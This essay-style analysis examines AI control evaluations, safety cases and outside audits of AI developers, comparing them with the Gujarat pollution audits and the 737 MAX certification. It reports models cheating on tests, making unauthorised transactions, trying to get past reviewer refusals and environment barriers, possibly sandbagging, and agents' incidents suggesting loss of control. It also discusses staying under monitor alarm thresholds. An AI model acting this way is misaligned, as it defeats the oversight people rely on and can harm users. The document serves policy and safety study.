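METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how much honest work a model can do. It is less suitable for deciding how strong safeguards need to be, because a model that gets around a test's rules has shown some of the ability that safeguards must withstand. Counting every successful cheat as a completed task can overstate the model's ability, since finding a shortcut may be much easier than doing 270 hours of work. For control, it would be more useful to report cheating separately and test the safeguards against it.

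METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Another evaluator using the same tasks and scoring rule could therefore measure a different rate of cheating.

### What the developer can choose

The settings a developer chooses for its tests can also affect the results as much as the model does. OpenAI tested its models on realistic office tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user before acting. Without the policy, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests and Astra in 6.8%. With it, the rates were 7.4% and 4.3%. Publishing only the second pair would make Sol look about five times safer. OpenAI published both. The policy is the default for its users, so the lower figures are relevant to ordinary use, but they are much less informative for a business that has replaced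 the default instructions with its own.

Repeating a test makes weak safeguards more likely to pass at least once. Suppose they have a 20% chance of passing each test. If the developer runs ten independent tests and reports only the best result, the chance of reporting a pass is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. To interpret that pass, readers need to know how many tests the developer ran.

Staff usually repeat a test for a good reason, because they have found a weakness and fixed it. But after enough rounds, the safeguards may work better against the test than against the real danger. The remedy is to keep some tests back until the work is finished. OpenAI did something similar for Astra's alignment by writing two tests after the model's training was complete. In one, an automated reviewer had refused an action, and Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the model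 met a warning or barrier in its working environment, and Sol tried to get past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These results are better evidence than a good score on tests that had guided the training, and they show that Astra still fails.

A developer may also deploy weaker safeguards than it tested. Suppose a company ran its control evaluation with reviewers checking 10% of the agent's work. If a budget cut or an increase in the agent's output later reduces that share to 2%, the company can no longer rely on the evaluation's result.

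### Letting people direct the attack

Defenders of control evaluations can reply that a model's awareness of being tested is mostly a problem when testers wait to see whether it misbehaves on its own. Testers can instead tell the model what to attempt, or carry out the attacks themselves. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents received a second task alongside their main one, and another model had to flag the runs where they pursued it. Such a test measures how well the monitor detects work on the second task, regardless of whether the agents would have done it unprompted.

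This answers the worry about candour well but the worry about sandbagging less completely, because an agent told to attack may still hold back. If people plan the attack and use the model only as a tool, the model's effort matters less, but their skill then limits how demanding the test can be. This constraint matters most for an agent doing research at the limit of what its reviewers understand.

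In a directed test, where a model is told to attack the safeguards, a successful attack proves that they can fail, regardless of the model's motives. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the safeguards may be strong or the attack may have been poor.

### Adding a margin

Another reply is that developers can allow for error, as engineers do when they build a bridge to carry more than its expected load. They can give the attackers more time and information than the deployed model would have, test with a weaker monitor than the one they will use, or assume the model is twice as capable as it appears.

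These precautions are sensible against small errors, but METR's results suggest that some errors aren't small. Doubling its lowest estimate for Sol gives about 23 hours, which is still below the upper end of that estimate's confidence interval and less than a third of the middle estimate. A margin wide enough to cover all three estimates could make the agent too restricted to be useful. And if the company gives the agent more access because of the margin, it may lose the added protection, like the taxi drivers who followed more closely once they had better brakes.

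### Safety cases and the conditions behind them

The most ambitious reply is for a developer to write down everything its argument depends on and keep checking it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have sketched one for AI control.

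Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that much of the work on AI safety cases uses the term without following enough of the method. In their view, it tends to treat a system as safe because the developer "cannot find issues with the system upon deployment". Aircraft engineers argue from decisions they made throughout design and construction as well as from tests, because passing the tests isn't enough to show that an aircraft is safe.

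They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the organisation already wanted to do. Greenblatt, one of the researchers who introduced AI control, has also criticised safety cases, saying that they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk from the start of development until the system is retired.

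Their criticism applies strongly to a control evaluation that a developer runs once, just before release. But careful development can't replace such a test, because the development may have failed in a way nobody can see. Feakins and colleagues outline their own safety case, which covers models that only appear aligned, among other things. Its evidence comes from existing AI safety research, so its conclusions can't be more certain than that research. They also expect many quantitative methods from older industries to struggle with AI.

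The idea that a safety case still needs checking after release carries over best. Rasmussen similarly wanted plant staff to keep to the conditions stated in a risk analysis. A control evaluation depends on similar conditions, and a company could likewise monitor whether they hold.

| Condition during the test | What staff can watch | Response if it no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers check 10% of the agent's work | Share reviewed each week | Add reviewers or reduce the agent's output |
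| Reviewers recognise 80% of bad edits | Results of seeded tests | Find out what they miss and test again |
| The agent can't reach the internet | Permissions and network traffic | Pause the agent until the barrier is restored |
| The attackers were at least as capable as the model | New measurements of its abilities | Reduce its access and repeat the evaluation |

The share of work reviewed is easy to count, so a company should know it. The model's ability is the hardest condition to monitor, because measurements can differ as much as METR's did and the model may perform below its full ability. The company should therefore state in its safety case which conditions staff can't check, so that nobody assumes they have been verified.

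Someone also needs the authority to stop the deployment when a condition on the list lapses. U.S. Bank's tests showed that its alert limits were too tight, but the bank kept the limits for years and then stopped the tests.

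## Whether outside audits can hold safeguards in place

A company under competitive pressure may keep up its safeguards if an outside auditor is checking them. But the company usually chooses the auditor, often pays it, and decides what to show it, so the auditor has reasons to be lenient. A field experiment in India measured how much difference this arrangement makes.

### The Gujarat experiment

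Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The rules for auditors were strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a factory more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

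In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these rules weren't working. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but measuring the pollution properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were apparently skipping measurements. The researchers had a second team measure the same pollutants and found that 29% of audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just under it.

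The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system, in which they randomly assigned each factory an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges that never audited these factories repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, typically ten days after the audit. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

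Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, which implies that the rate of false reports fell from 29% to about 6%. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully when the factory had neither chosen nor paid them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

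Repeating a fifth of the measurements was enough to make regular cheating risky. If the colleges chose each measurement independently, an auditor who falsified ten had only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none would be repeated.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts support one another. Re-checks alone would be a weak remedy, for example, because an auditor who wanted to be rehired would benefit from a reputation for leniency. The experiment also lasted only two years, and auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters only on the day of the visit.

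Pollution is easier to audit than an AI company. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same equipment and get a comparable number, but if a safety experiment is subtly biased, a second reviewer may miss the same flaw the first one missed.

### Boeing certifies its own aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration authorises employees of aircraft manufacturers to do part of the certification on its behalf, and Boeing used this arrangement for the 737 MAX. According to NBC San Diego, the plane's two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed all 346 people on board and led to a worldwide grounding that lasted 20 months.

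Investigators found that flight control software called MCAS contributed to both accidents. As Barkett and colleagues recount, it could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing had expanded MCAS's authority during development and assessed each change as acceptable.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The arrangement for having Boeing employees work on the FAA's behalf did not ensure that they were independent enough, and FAA engineers had trouble balancing their own certification work with overseeing Boeing's. World of Aviation reports that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had just 47 employees.

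Boeing's influence continued after the crashes. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that while the FAA was recertifying the aircraft, Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. It also found that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review.

This is weaker evidence about cause than the Gujarat experiment, because there is no comparable 737 MAX that the FAA certified entirely by itself. The inspector general also credits the FAA with a historically excellent safety record. Relying on a manufacturer's own staff can evidently work for a long time, and it makes sense because they know the aircraft best. But the regulator needs someone who understands the aircraft well enough to notice if they misjudge a danger.

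### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, after that summer's incidents, Anthropic pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The arrangements that followed differ considerably.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute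 the redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

The exclusion of architecture could matter because an evaluator who can't see how a model is built may find it harder to judge whether a monitor will keep working on the next model. Some experts already worry that designs like Astra's will lead to models whose reasoning nobody can read.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider widening SecureBio's rights after the review.

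OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months and will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

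OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a similar objection from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before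 the two discuss anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Earlier failures suggest that the missing conversations are a serious limitation. An auditor who read only formal documents could have missed both the early sightings of the agents' message board at OpenAI and U.S. Bank's main reason for ending its tests below the alert threshold.

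### The accord and the laws

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and method.

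The European Commission has much stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, and it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request access to the source code, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines. The developer can't replace the Commission with a more lenient reviewer, so this arrangement comes closest to the random assignment in Gujarat.

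OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet the EU's code of practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Under the framework, the company makes the first judgement about whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. It also promises to document the foreseeable conditions under which that judgement may no longer hold, which gives an outside reviewer something specific to check. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get round oversight.

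Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. These would give a company a regular reason to keep its records in order, but models change so quickly that the company might replace both its model and the model's monitors between audits. A registry of auditors, such as California's, can help companies and the public identify who does this work. But when factories in Gujarat hired their own auditors, 29% of audits contained false reports of compliance, even though the auditors were certified.

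| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer can see | Whether findings bind | Whether it covers monitoring settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what risk staff see, with three exclusions | No, but METR can publish | METR can assess the company's practices |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI | Agreed models and records; some can speak to approved staff | No, but some will publish reports | In part, through a planned test of the monitors |
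| White House accord | Each company | Left to each arrangement | No, though the board committee should see that problems are fixed | Whether monitoring works as intended |
| European Commission | The Commission | Documents and the model, including source code | Yes | Indirectly, as part of managing serious risks |

Who pays the evaluators is less clear. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially, which removes part of the conflict of interest that Gujarat's auditors had. But an evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer to give it access, and a developer that dislikes a report can choose a different evaluator next time.

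Audit findings that don't bind a company may still affect it if a court or regulator reads them. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its assessors. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Published audits could provide evidence for such cases, which gives audits more influence but also gives companies a reason to keep damaging findings out of them.

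### Working as intended

The accord asks an outsider to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Such an audit would catch a monitor that has stopped running or that misses activity it was designed to flag. It might not catch a monitor whose owner has chosen bad settings. U.S. Bank intended its software to produce about 500 alerts a month, and it did, so an auditor who compared the system with the bank's intention would have found no fault.

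One objection is that audits only check paperwork. The 737 MAX's certification supports this objection, because everyone followed the process and the FAA still misunderstood MCAS. Someone auditing an AI company could likewise confirm that it reviews 2% of its agents' work, as its policy requires, without asking whether 2% is enough.

An auditor has to test what the checks miss. When U.S. Bank's own staff did this, a sample of only 47 cases showed that the alert limits were too tight. An outside auditor could have reached the same conclusion in a few weeks without reading the bank's other files, as long as the auditor, not the bank, chose the cases.

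OpenAI's agreement with METR comes closest to an outside audit that could hold safeguards in place. METR has already taken part in a stress test of OpenAI's monitors, and the two have preliminarily agreed on another assessment. Such an assessment could show whether a change in an alarm threshold had weakened protection, if METR can examine activity that the monitors did not flag.

### Six people and a large company

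Even an auditor with the right question may lack the staff to answer it. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal reports and test results. At 30 seconds each, reviewing the Hugging Face agents' messages and files alone would take all six people about two and a half weeks.

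Krell is right if the aim is to review everything. A team that draws random samples can learn a good deal with far fewer people, as the re-checks in Gujarat showed. But the team still needs experts who can recognise subtle faults in the samples. Barkett and colleagues argue that this expertise comes from building advanced models, so it accumulates inside the developers, and outsiders fall further behind each year in what they can assess.

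The shortage also makes the checks less independent of one another. METR is evaluating both Anthropic and OpenAI, which lets it compare them, but a kind of misbehaviour that METR doesn't think to look for could go unnoticed at both.

Requiring audits won't by itself create the experts needed to do them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a similar point about OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, which includes third-party audits. It says the blueprint reads as "a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated ...".

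Confidentiality limits even a well-staffed audit team. NDTV reports that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical feasibility reasons. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the exact score at which a monitor raises an alarm would help anyone trying to stay just below it. But a company can show that score to an auditor without publishing it, so the need for secrecy is a better argument against full publication than against giving auditors full access.

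Auditors can also be captured, meaning that they come to serve the interests of the company they check. Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators' practice of placing examiners permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who are not funded by the developer and whose access doesn't depend on its cooperation. They point to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of both the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full.

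### Keeping up the pressure

An outside audit, like the safety campaigns Rasmussen wrote about, works only while people continue it. A four-month project at OpenAI can expose problems present during that time, but it can't stop the company from cutting its audits afterward.

Even after the 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, outside pressure on Boeing had only a partial effect. The inspector general's review of the 737 MAX made 14 recommendations, and the FAA agreed to all of them. In October 2024, the Department of Transportation OIG (2024) reported weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production and made 16 more recommendations. It found that the FAA still struggled to deal with allegations of undue pressure inside Boeing.

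The overseers can also lose interest. Gujarat's regulator thought the audits so inaccurate that it barely reviewed them, and industry then went to court to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that nobody followed up on the results. Better audits restored some of the requirement's effect because the regulator was willing to penalise the worst polluters. The AI companies' arrangements mostly depend on embarrassment, which may fade once the public is used to critical reports.

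### The case for leaving it to developers

The strongest argument for letting developers set their own audit budgets and alarm thresholds is that they know far more about the work. Which tasks are riskiest can change with every model, and a monitor may need a new threshold within days of an update. If a law required companies to review 10% of their agents' output, they could comply with the least effort by reviewing the easiest 10%. A fixed threshold could also produce more false alarms than reviewers could handle as the volume of work grew. OpenAI's point that no standards exist for embedded evaluation counts against writing detailed rules now, since early rules could lock in methods that soon stop working.

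Developers also have their own reasons to be careful. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who strongly supports the METR arrangement, calls models going rogue "an actual business risk". The people who run a monitor are also usually the first to know when it breaks, and each outsider with deep access adds to the risk that a company's secrets will leak.

These are good reasons for developers to choose the settings, but they don't show that only developers should check the results. The business risk to a company is smaller than the risk to everyone else, since the company doesn't bear all the harm its agents do to others. A company can also know its checks miss a lot and still not fix them, as U.S. Bank did.

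Under Gujarat's new audit system, factories still decided which filters to buy and how to run their boilers, and the dirtiest ones cut their pollution once the regulator was likely to learn the truth. An AI developer could likewise set its own alarm thresholds, while an outside auditor it hadn't chosen checked a random sample of the work its monitors had let through and published how much was harmful.
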